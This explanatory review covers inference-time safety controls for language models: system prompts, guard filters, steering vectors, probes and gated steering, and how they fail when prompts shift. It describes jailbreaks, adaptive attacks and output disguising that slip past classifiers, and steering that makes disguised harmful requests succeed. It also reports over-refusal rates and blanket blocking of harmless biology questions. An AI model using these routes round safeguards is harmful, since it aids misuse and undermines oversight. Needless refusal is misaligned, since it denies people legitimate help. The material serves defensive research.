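# Do inference-time safety controls hold up when users' prompts change?

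## Safety controls that act while a model runs, and how prompts shift

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that stay fixed while people use the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and an inference-time control is a safety measure that acts during inference without changing the weights. Some controls are instructions that come before the user's messages. Others screen prompts and responses, change the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, or alter how it chooses the next word.

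Developers tune and test each control on one set of prompts, but the public then sends different ones. A filter that catches nearly every dangerous request in testing may do worse on requests in another language, or on the sixtieth message of a conversation, even though the filter itself hasn't changed.

### Why developers add controls to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It then goes through post-training, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into instruction tuning, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Safety training mostly uses human preferences. In the standard method, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the second model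 scores highly.

Safety training teaches by example, and Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* that the examples are finite while the possible inputs are practically unlimited. Framing a harmful request as role-play or a hypothetical can move it outside the range of inputs where training is effective. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, likewise treat inference-time methods as a supplement to training, not a replacement for it.

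There are also more practical reasons to use controls that act while a model runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company released in June, reports that the model had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic mostly dealt with this by rewriting the instructions in its own chat product, which is much quicker than retraining, and left the fix in training to later models. But the new instructions reach only the people who use that product. A developer who accesses the model directly and writes no such instructions gets the original behaviour.

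Controls also let a company offer the same weights under different rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. The model's public release depends on Fable's safeguards.

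### The path of one message

Suppose someone types "How many of these can I take at once?" into a pharmacy's chatbot. The pharmacy's software adds that message to the end of a longer text, which starts with the system prompt (the developer's instructions), followed by the conversation so far. The system prompt might tell the model to give only the doses on the label and to direct anyone in distress to a crisis line. Anyone who can send the model text can write a system prompt, without access to the model's internals. However, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that a prompt can request a behaviour but not guarantee it.

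An input filter may check the message before the model answers. The simplest is a list of forbidden words, which Tran and colleagues note is easily defeated by paraphrasing. A guard model, a separate language model that labels text as allowed or not, works better but requires running a second model. These filters need only text, so the pharmacy could run one itself. But the example message is hard to filter because it contains no alarming word, and whether it is dangerous depends on what "these" are and on what the person wrote twenty minutes earlier.

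The model now turns the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that developers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way, for instance towards refusal. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and returns a score. Both require access to the model's internals. The company that hosts the model has this access, as does anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines, but a pharmacy that rents a model through an ordinary interface does not.

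Anthropic nearly used steering in a major product. The first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described a plan to limit the model's help with frontier AI development through hidden changes to prompts and steering vectors, among other methods. After an outcry, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and switched to a visible handover to another model. Critics objected to the secrecy, so the episode provides no evidence about whether the steering would have worked.

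After its last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Decoding picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the cycle again, until the answer is complete. A decoding control can forbid certain tokens or change their probabilities. SafeDecoding, one of the methods that Saglam and Kalogerias review, compares the model's probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model and raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the safety-trained model. This requires the scores behind the probabilities, which a developer who receives only finished text does not have.

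The last control is the output filter, which reads the answer while the model is writing it or after it is finished. Reading only the answer proved to be a weakness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the output looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the prompt. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the answer in batches of tokens alongside the prompt.

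In practice the stages overlap. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues starts with a probe that screens all traffic using little compute. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier and can block the answer. The first probe is a gate, meaning a test that decides, for each prompt or token, whether a further control applies. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifiers flag.

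*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a further layer that acts after the model answers. A short instruction after each of Claude's responses asks it to assess the safety of the conversation so far. On Fable 5, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of real misuse caught. The assessment comes too late to stop the answer it follows, but it can send the conversation to a human reviewer.

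### Failure rates are averages over a mix of prompts

The failure rate of a controlled system is the share of prompts, from a stated distribution, on which it misbehaves. The distribution is part of the definition. If traffic divides into kinds of prompt, with q_k the share of kind k and r_k the failure rate on that kind, the overall rate is

R = Σ q_k r_k

so that each kind counts in proportion to how often it turns up. The figures below are invented, to show how this works for a chatbot whose traffic changes after launch.

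| Kind of chat | Failure rate | Share at launch | Contribution to R | Share later | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% | 85% | 0.085% |
| Long | 2% | 4% | 0.080% | 10% | 0.200% |
| Long and emotional | 10% | 1% | 0.100% | 5% | 0.500% |
| All chats | | 100% | **0.275%** | 100% | **0.785%** |

A developer who tests only short chats measures a failure rate of 0.1%, well under half the true rate at launch. Long emotional chats make up 1% of conversations but produce more than a third of the failures. Later, as more people come to the chatbot for company or comfort, the overall failure rate nearly triples, even though the control's failure rate on each kind of chat stays the same.

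Real systems show this kind of gap between types of prompt. In child-safety tests of Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, Anthropic found that the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. Length explains only part of this gap, because the simulated users in the longer tests also try to lead the model astray step by step, and the grading differs. Still, Anthropic's reviewers saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the model scored 100% on the longer conversations.

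The same card shows why a failure rate needs to be reported with the distribution of prompts it was measured on. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, a failure rate of 5.33%. Anthropic chose these requests because they were harmful, so estimating the rate for all traffic requires multiplying 5.33% by the share of traffic that such requests make up.

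Coverage is how much of the distribution of prompts in actual use the test represents, and how well. In the invented example, a test of short chats leaves out 5% of the launch traffic. If nothing is known about those chats, R could be anywhere from 0.095%, if they never fail, to 5.095%, if they always do. Even a test that includes them may have too few to estimate their failure rate well. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten long emotional ones, with one expected failure among them. Replaying real traffic helps include the missing kinds of chats, and statistical bounds show how much uncertainty remains when the sample contains only a few of them.

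### Three ways for prompts to shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the prompts a control was built or tested on and the prompts it receives in use. The table shows the mildest form, in which the mix of familiar prompts changes but the failure rate for each kind stays the same. A developer who has measured those rates for every kind can calculate the new overall rate from traffic counts alone.

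New kinds of prompt are worse, because there is no r_k for them to put into the sum. They can appear when a chatbot opens in a new country, or when the company adds a feature that lets users paste in whole medical records. Researchers call such prompts out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ in source or kind from the prompts used to develop the control. Steering is exposed to this problem because, as Saglam and Kalogerias observe, its directions come from a fixed calibration set and have to carry over to other prompts.

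Ordinary users produce large shifts in prompts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, and grouped them by month, user group and place. They compared the groups using MAUVE, which measures the overlap between two bodies of text and gives scores near 0 when the texts are very different. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. MAUVE does not show whether a low score comes from a changed mix of existing kinds of prompt or from new kinds.

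They then fine-tuned small models on one group's prompts and compared them with models fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. This is good evidence that prompts shift, but much weaker evidence about safety controls. The comparisons tested instruction following, the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the loss rate does not measure how much worse the answers were.

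A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Someone who has found one can send it repeatedly, so protection against attackers depends on the highest failure rate they can find, however rare such prompts are in ordinary traffic. A control that fails on one prompt in a million may perform very well on real traffic but offer little protection against an attacker who knows that prompt. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also adjusts the search in response to the defence. Anthropic tests for this with an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the protected model, receives feedback on which attempts the safeguards block, and can rewind the conversation to try another route.

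### Failing by doing too much

A safety control can fail by blocking harmless use as well as by letting harm through, and developers sometimes accept overblocking on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because research on a treatment can look much like work on a weapon. At launch, the model's safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users could now expect questions about lab results and symptoms, among others, to get through.

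Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Its rate is measured on a different set of requests from the rate of harmful answers, so the balance between the two depends on the mix of prompts. The Fable 5.1 system prompt cut failures on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but raised refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from zero to 0.34%. Per hundred requests of each type, that is 4.86 fewer harmful answers and 0.34 more needless refusals. If harmless sensitive requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, the system prompt causes more needless refusals than it prevents harmful answers. It may still be worth using, since one harmful answer can matter far more than one refusal, but test scores alone are not enough to decide that.

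A control can also weaken another safeguard. A steering vector changes the activations that a probe reads, so if the developer trained the probe on the unsteered model, the probe's threshold may no longer fit. Testing each control separately would miss this. It is also a mistake to treat a test of some safeguards as a test of the whole system. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests of Fable 5.1 without the real-time probes and monitoring it uses in production, so those scores reflect only the model's training and system prompt.

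## Why a steering vector works on some prompts and backfires on others

Developers compute a steering vector from a set of examples, and it stays the same whatever the user writes. Its average effect is usually to move the model in the intended direction, but on a single prompt the effect may be strong, negligible or the opposite of what the developer wanted. Researchers have measured how often this happens and found properties of the training examples that partly predict it.

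### How contrastive activation addition works

Most of the measurements concern contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The method starts from pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show the behaviour of interest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates short-sightedness with a question in which the model chooses between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now. One text in the pair is the question followed by B, the short-sighted answer, and the other is the question followed by A.

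The developer runs both texts through the model, records the activations at the answer letter in one chosen layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. Whatever the two texts have in common, such as the topic of money, largely cancels out. The steering vector is the average of these differences over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)]

Here x_i is a question, y_i⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y_i⁻ is the other answer, and a gives the activations at the chosen layer. Developers average over many pairs because a single pair also reflects its particular wording. Rimsky and colleagues used hundreds of pairs, and Braun found that about 150 gave a stable direction for most behaviours. Developers also shuffle which letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour, since otherwise the vector might just encode "B rather than A".

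When the model is in use, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Rimsky and colleagues make this change at every token position after the user's prompt.

Developers usually choose the layer by trying several on questions they kept out of the average. A common shortcut is to steer at the middle layer, but this can fail. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested arithmetic, capital cities and other simple completions on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Steering at the middle layer did little or nothing, while steering at late layers worked. The middle layer was a good choice for refusal in a different small model.

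Steering is just as sensitive to strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 target features (from using emojis to adopting a persona) and 50 prompts. As α rises, responses first lack the feature, then show it in a coherent answer, and finally become incoherent. Over the whole range of strengths, only 11% to 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and how the researchers computed the vector. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between features and, to a lesser extent, between prompts.

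### One vector, opposite effects

A small invented example shows how the same vector can help on one prompt and harm on another. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough here. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse more harmful requests and has four training pairs. In three pairs the request is direct, and the activations for refusing differ from those for complying by (3, 0). In the fourth pair the request is framed as fiction, and the difference is (−1, 2). The steering vector is then

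v = [3 × (3, 0) + (−1, 2)] / 4 = (2, 0.5)

Suppose that the model's later layers turn the activations (x, y) into a refusal score, and that the model refuses when the score is above zero. The score is x for direct requests and −x + 2y for fictional ones. The two formulas can differ because the later layers are nonlinear and also use the rest of the prompt. Adding αv raises the score of a direct request by 2α but lowers the score of a fictional request by α, because −2α + α = −α.

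| Request | Activations | Score without steering | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, close to refusal | (−1, 1) | −1 | **+1** | **+5** |
| Direct, far from refusal | (−5, 0) | −5 | −3 | **+1** |
| Fictional | (1.5, 1) | **+0.5** | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Bold scores are refusals. Without steering, the model refuses only the fictional request. At α = 1, it refuses the first request but complies with the fictional one. At α = 3, it also refuses the second request, but the fictional request's score moves even further from refusal. No positive strength helps with fictional requests.

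The two direct requests differ only in how much of the behaviour is present before steering. Contrastive activation addition adds the same amount whatever that starting level is, so the chosen strength does not fully determine what the model does, a weakness Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024).

If traffic has the same mix as the training pairs, the average refusal score rises by 1.25 for each unit of α, so the vector appears to work. The same vector lowers the average score once fictional requests make up more than two thirds of the traffic.

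When the steering strength α is small, the same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions. If g(x) is the direction in which the score for prompt x rises fastest, steering along v changes that score by roughly α g(x)·v. The vector backfires when g(x) and v are more than 90 degrees apart.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure these reversals widely. It used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly from a collection that tests a model's personality, opinions and attitudes to risky behaviour such as seeking power. The main models were the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

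For each question they computed

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. A higher m means a stronger preference for the target answer. They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability. In the invented example it would be 2 for direct requests and −1 for fictional ones. Tan and colleagues call an input with a negative slope anti-steerable, because stronger steering makes the target answer less likely.

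Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had them. Most inputs about accepting a new, equally harmless goal clustered around a high positive slope, while inputs about preferring immediate rewards split into two groups. Earlier papers had mostly reported averages, which would hide that split.

A negative slope means that the control pushes the model away from the target answer. A model that strongly prefers that answer may still choose it. Whether the push changes the answer depends on how close the model was to switching, so a dataset can have half its inputs anti-steerable without a 50% failure rate.

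The question format also causes some of the reversals. A vector that only made the model more likely to answer A would backfire whenever the target answer was B, which is half the time in a balanced dataset. Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters to prevent this, but still found that models were easier to steer towards one letter, and that the favoured letter changed from dataset to dataset. In some datasets, the letter and whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No" together explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

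This makes it hard to estimate from the results how often steering would backfire in a real chatbot, whose answers are free text. Reversals that depend on answer letters should disappear there, but other accidental features of a prompt could cause new ones. Tan and colleagues relied on earlier findings that multiple-choice preferences generally track behaviour in open-ended answers, and did not test this themselves.

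### Vectors often carry over to new prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the surrounding instructions change. They replaced the system prompt, or put a sentence before the user's question, to encourage or discourage the target behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, the added sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. In the hardest cases, they computed the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user instruction that discouraged it, or the reverse.

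Steering tended to work well on the same datasets before and after the prompts changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the datasets in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) This is evidence that a good vector captures something more general than the wording of its training prompts. But steering was weaker on average after the change, especially for Qwen. The correlations also compare averages for whole datasets, so they do not show that steering kept working on the same individual questions.

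Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts, but the relationship was weak (the correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Tan and colleagues point out that this is awkward for a safety control, because developers most want steering where the model would not otherwise behave as they want.

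A change of language is a larger shift than one added sentence. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested 13 methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering, plain instructions and light fine-tuning, with prompts in other languages. For most methods the intended effect changed little, and for several it was as strong or stronger. But the side effects grew on the new prompts, with a larger loss in instruction following for 11 of the 13 methods and a larger loss in fluency for 9. A developer who checked only whether the target behaviour appeared would have missed this.

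A steering vector can also work on new prompts after failing on the ones used to train it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) covers vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue planted in the prompt. Where a vector was applied mattered more than where it was trained. With Qwen 3.5 9B, steering worked consistently on only one set of questions, GPQA, but vectors trained on any of the datasets worked there, even those that had no effect on their own training data. Results from development can therefore understate or overstate a vector's effect in a new setting.

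### The geometry of success and failure

Some behaviours steer much better than others, and poor training prompts may be one reason. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by computing vectors from seven types of prompt. Some ended with the answer filled in, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and others combined these features. The test questions kept the same format throughout. They ran the experiment on Llama 2 7B, using 36 of the datasets that Tan and colleagues had used.

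Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Yet every prompt type had a positive effect on average, and none clearly beat the others. About a third of test inputs moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

A steering vector only needs some component in a useful direction, so two vectors almost at right angles can work equally well. For example, if a score is x + y, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises it by the same amount.

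Agreement among the training pairs was the better predictor. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Braun and colleagues measured agreement by taking the difference in activations for each pair and computing its cosine similarity with the average difference. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, and the average may describe few of them. In the invented example, the three direct requests have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with v, and the fictional one has −0.22.

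A second predictor is separability. It measures how well the two groups of activations, with and without the behaviour, stand apart along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2]

d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, they overlap by about 62% at d′ = 1 and by less than 5% at d′ = 4. A larger d′ was also associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

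Braun's thesis extends this work with the same model and datasets, so it is not an independent replication. It found that the sizes of the individual differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable behaviours, which suggests that the main problem is disagreement in their direction. A typical difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, because more of the differences cancelled out in the averaging.

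The thesis also gives evidence against agreement being a cause of successful steering. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Agreement helps to compare behaviours when the prompt format stays the same, but a developer cannot make a behaviour steerable simply by rewriting the training prompts to raise the agreement score.

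All this evidence came from one 2023 model. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personality, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety knowledge. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total spread of activations within the two groups.

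The ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models and was 0.76 overall. Agreement with the average vector did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82, while more elaborate measures of the shape of the activations did worse. The ratio's correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for layer, and also after controlling for dataset, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because some layers, or some datasets, have both cleaner activations and stronger steering. However, the rank correlation after controlling for dataset was only 0.56, so the ratio is less dependable for ranking layers within a single dataset.

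Bhattarai and Alhanai then built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the averaged vector recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). It was much less related to how many other features were active at once. This supports the idea that steering fails when the average misses the true direction, but does not prove that real models fail for the same reason.

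A model can also contain information about a behaviour without being easy to steer, so an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that adding a vector will change the behaviour. In Braun's data, classifiers could often separate the two groups of activations even when the groups overlapped along the steering direction. In Billa's test of capital cities in Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover every answer from the activations, but the model's own output step, applied early at the best layer, recovered only 28%. Across 24 simpler concepts and five models, the accuracy of that early output step predicted the strength of steering well, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91.

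### Can the training data warn of failures on new prompts?

These predictors give one score for a behaviour, or for a behaviour at one layer. Developers can use a bad score to rule out a vector that is likely to be unreliable everywhere, but a good score doesn't mean the vector will work on every prompt. Even for the six most steerable behaviours in Braun's experiments, steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on between 9.5% and 22.5% of test inputs, depending on the type of training prompt.

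A score computed on the training pairs also doesn't measure how the vector affects new kinds of prompt. Suppose the developer in the invented example hadn't thought to include fictional requests. The three remaining pairs all give the same direction, so the average cosine similarity improves from 0.67 to 1. But the steering vector becomes (3, 0), and its effect on fictional requests worsens from −1 to −3 per unit of strength.

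The published correlations don't cover prompts that differ in kind from the training data. Braun tested each vector on new questions from the dataset that supplied its training pairs, and Bhattarai and Alhanai split each dataset in half. Both tests show that the predictors work for unseen questions from the same dataset.

Steering the model on the new prompts and measuring what happens is the more reliable way to test an existing vector. A developer could also turn some of the new prompts into pairs and check whether their differences line up with the vector. That might reveal a problem, but it could mislead, because among the seven prompt types, vectors with very low similarity sometimes steer equally well. Braun also found that vectors from different prompt types often succeeded on different individual questions, and that some of these patterns of success were negatively correlated. Replacing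 one vector with another can therefore leave the failure rate unchanged while moving the failures to other prompts.

Fan and colleagues show that a partial warning is possible once a prompt has arrived. Their method lets the steered model write a few tokens, runs the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compares the activations. A classifier then predicts whether the full response will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and is averaged here over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 on new combinations of prompt and familiar feature and about 0.7 on features it had never seen. (These figures are for vectors made by averaging differences; the classifier did somewhat worse with vectors from another method.)

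The classifier identified 87% to 93% of over-steered responses, but mislabeled 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. Software could use these predictions to adjust the steering strength for each prompt, or to decide whether to steer at all. This would require extra computation for every strength tested, and it can't estimate failure rates before any prompts have been collected. Fan and colleagues drew all 50 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so the accuracy may not carry over to jailbreaks or long conversations.

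## Side effects of steering, and steering applied only when needed

A steering vector can have its intended effect and still weaken a safeguard that the developer didn't mean to change. Many behaviours depend on the same activations, so steering one often changes others. To limit this, researchers have built controls that steer only some prompts or only some tokens. These controls have done well in several tests, but they have to detect which prompts or tokens need steering, and that detection can also fail on new prompts.

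### Fewer needless refusals, but more successful jailbreaks

Over-refusal seems a natural target for steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four chat models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, towards answering such requests. They then checked whether steering reduced the models' general ability or made them less likely to refuse harmful requests, both plain ones and ones disguised with a jailbreak.

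They compared five steering methods. One averages differences in activations, much like contrastive activation addition. Another takes its direction from a probe, and two more learn a vector by optimisation. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes separate directions for needless and justified refusals, subtracts some of their overlap from the needless-refusal direction, and removes the result from the activations.

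To preserve justified refusals, Goyal and Daumé included training examples for the first four methods in which the model refuses a harmful request. They also chose the steering strengths that best balanced answering harmless requests with refusing harmful ones. The training and tuning did not include jailbreaks. For the final test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreaks and had a guard model score the answers. In the table, a safety score of 1 means the guard model found no harm, and each range covers the five methods.

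| Model | Plain harmful requests: score before | Change after steering | Disguised requests: score before | Change after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

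A developer who tested Llama 3.1 8B only on plain harmful requests would probably approve most of these vectors. On disguised requests, the same vectors lowered the model's safety score by between a third and just over half. The benefit was that the model answered 88% to 94% of harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 84%. The probe had both the largest gain on these requests and the largest loss on disguised ones.

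The protective training examples made little difference. When Goyal and Daumé left them out, Llama 3.1 8B's score on disguised requests fell by between 0.27 and 0.32, about as much as it did with them included.

To find out why, they compared the model's activations at the end of each prompt. Disguised harmful requests had activations close to those of harmless requests. The steering vectors push the model towards compliance along a direction that separates harmless requests from harmful ones, so they push a disguised request further towards an answer. A plain harmful request starts far from the boundary between the two groups, and the same push may not move it across.

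This account is plausible but unproven. The evidence for it is a plot that reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and Goyal and Daumé did not test it by changing how close the disguised requests were to harmless ones.

The same pattern appeared in a task with no attacker. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Without a passage, the steered models answered about as accurately as before. But when the passage was on a related topic but irrelevant to the question, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.25. The steering vector seems to have made the model rely more on any passage, useful or not. A user could trigger this failure by pasting the wrong page into a chatbot.

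### Vectors for other traits also change refusals

Those experiments aimed to change how often models refuse. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, instead steered six models along traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. They used contrastive activation addition on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer.

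Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The largest changes came from combining steering with simple, well-known jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests the change was typically under 15 points, with exceptions such as Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave unsafe answers to 4% of these requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. With a simple jailbreak added, the steered model's rate reached 80%.

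A trait's name does not reliably predict how steering towards it will affect attacks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, since it makes a model more agreeable. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

Geometry was a better guide. Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, then adding αv to the activations changes their component along r by

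α(v · r)

A vector that points partly against r therefore weakens refusal, whatever else it does. In tests with one type of jailbreak, the cosine similarity between v and r explained 85% to 91% of the variation in the vectors' effect on attack success in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen 2.5 3B. Within the Qwen family, the same degree of overlap had a larger effect in larger models. *SteerCheck* (2026), a separate audit of steering, also reports effects that depend on the model.

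To test whether the overlap causes the change, Li and colleagues subtracted it from the vector:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

For example, if the second coordinate measures refusal, r is (0, 1). A trait vector of (3, −1) then lowers refusal by 1, and the corrected vector (3, 0) leaves it unchanged. In the real models, this correction reduced the effect on attack success but did not remove it. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, and it gives developers a quick check to run before they release a vector.

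But a small overlap doesn't guarantee safety. Partial orthogonalisation uses a similar subtraction, yet Goyal and Daumé found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on disguised requests by 0.25. This may be because the refusal direction comes from plain harmful prompts, while refusing a disguised request may also depend on other directions.

### Gates that choose which prompts to steer

Instead of correcting the vector, a developer can apply it to fewer prompts. A gated control replaces the activations h with

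h′ = h + α g(x) v

where g(x) is 1 if the gate fires on prompt x and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts where the gate stays off, the model behaves exactly as it would without steering, so there are no side effects.

In the previous section's invented example, steering helped on direct requests but backfired on a fictional one. A gate that applied steering only to direct requests would keep the benefit and avoid the harm. But this would move some of the difficulty from the vector to the gate, which would have to tell direct requests from fictional ones, even in phrasings the developer had never seen.

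Gates differ in how they make this decision. Conditional activation steering, or CAST, computes a score from the activations at one layer and steers when the score crosses a threshold. Latent Guard uses prototypes, which are typical activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and compares each new prompt with both. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose a third kind of gate, which measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction r_l at each of the model's L layers:

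s(x) = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l(x), r_l)

The gate turns steering on when this average is above zero. Averaging over the layers makes the decision less sensitive to noise in any one layer, and because the cut-off is fixed at zero, there is no threshold to tune.

Kwon and colleagues compared the three gates on Llama 3.1 8B. They built the Latent Guard prototypes and the new gate's refusal direction from one set of malicious instructions and one set of ordinary requests. They took the test prompts from four datasets not used to build any of the gates, two of mathematics problems and two of harmful requests.

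CAST's gate, using the layer and threshold that its own search procedure selected, wrongly activated on many of the mathematics problems. Latent Guard's gate missed many hostile prompts. The new gate separated the mathematics problems from the hostile prompts more consistently. This is evidence that a boundary chosen on one pair of datasets may fit others badly, but the new gate's developers ran the comparison, and it covers only two kinds of prompt.

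There is also a limit to what a gate based on refusal can do. It fires when the model's activations already lean towards refusing, so it may stay off for harmful requests that the model fails to recognise, which are the ones where steering would help most. Kwon and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the refusals themselves, for which this matters less. Once their gate fires, they apply one vector for refusing and another for explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. The strengths change as the answer grows:

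λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) × (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) × (1 + √(i/T))

where i is the number of steps so far and T is the maximum length. A quarter of the way to that maximum, the push towards refusal has halved and the push towards an alternative is 1.5 times its starting strength.

Gating would not easily solve the problem Goyal and Daumé found either. A gate for reducing over-refusal would have to activate on harmless requests that look harmful and stay off for disguised harmful requests. If the disguised requests have activations close to those of harmless ones, a gate that uses the same activations will not reliably distinguish them.

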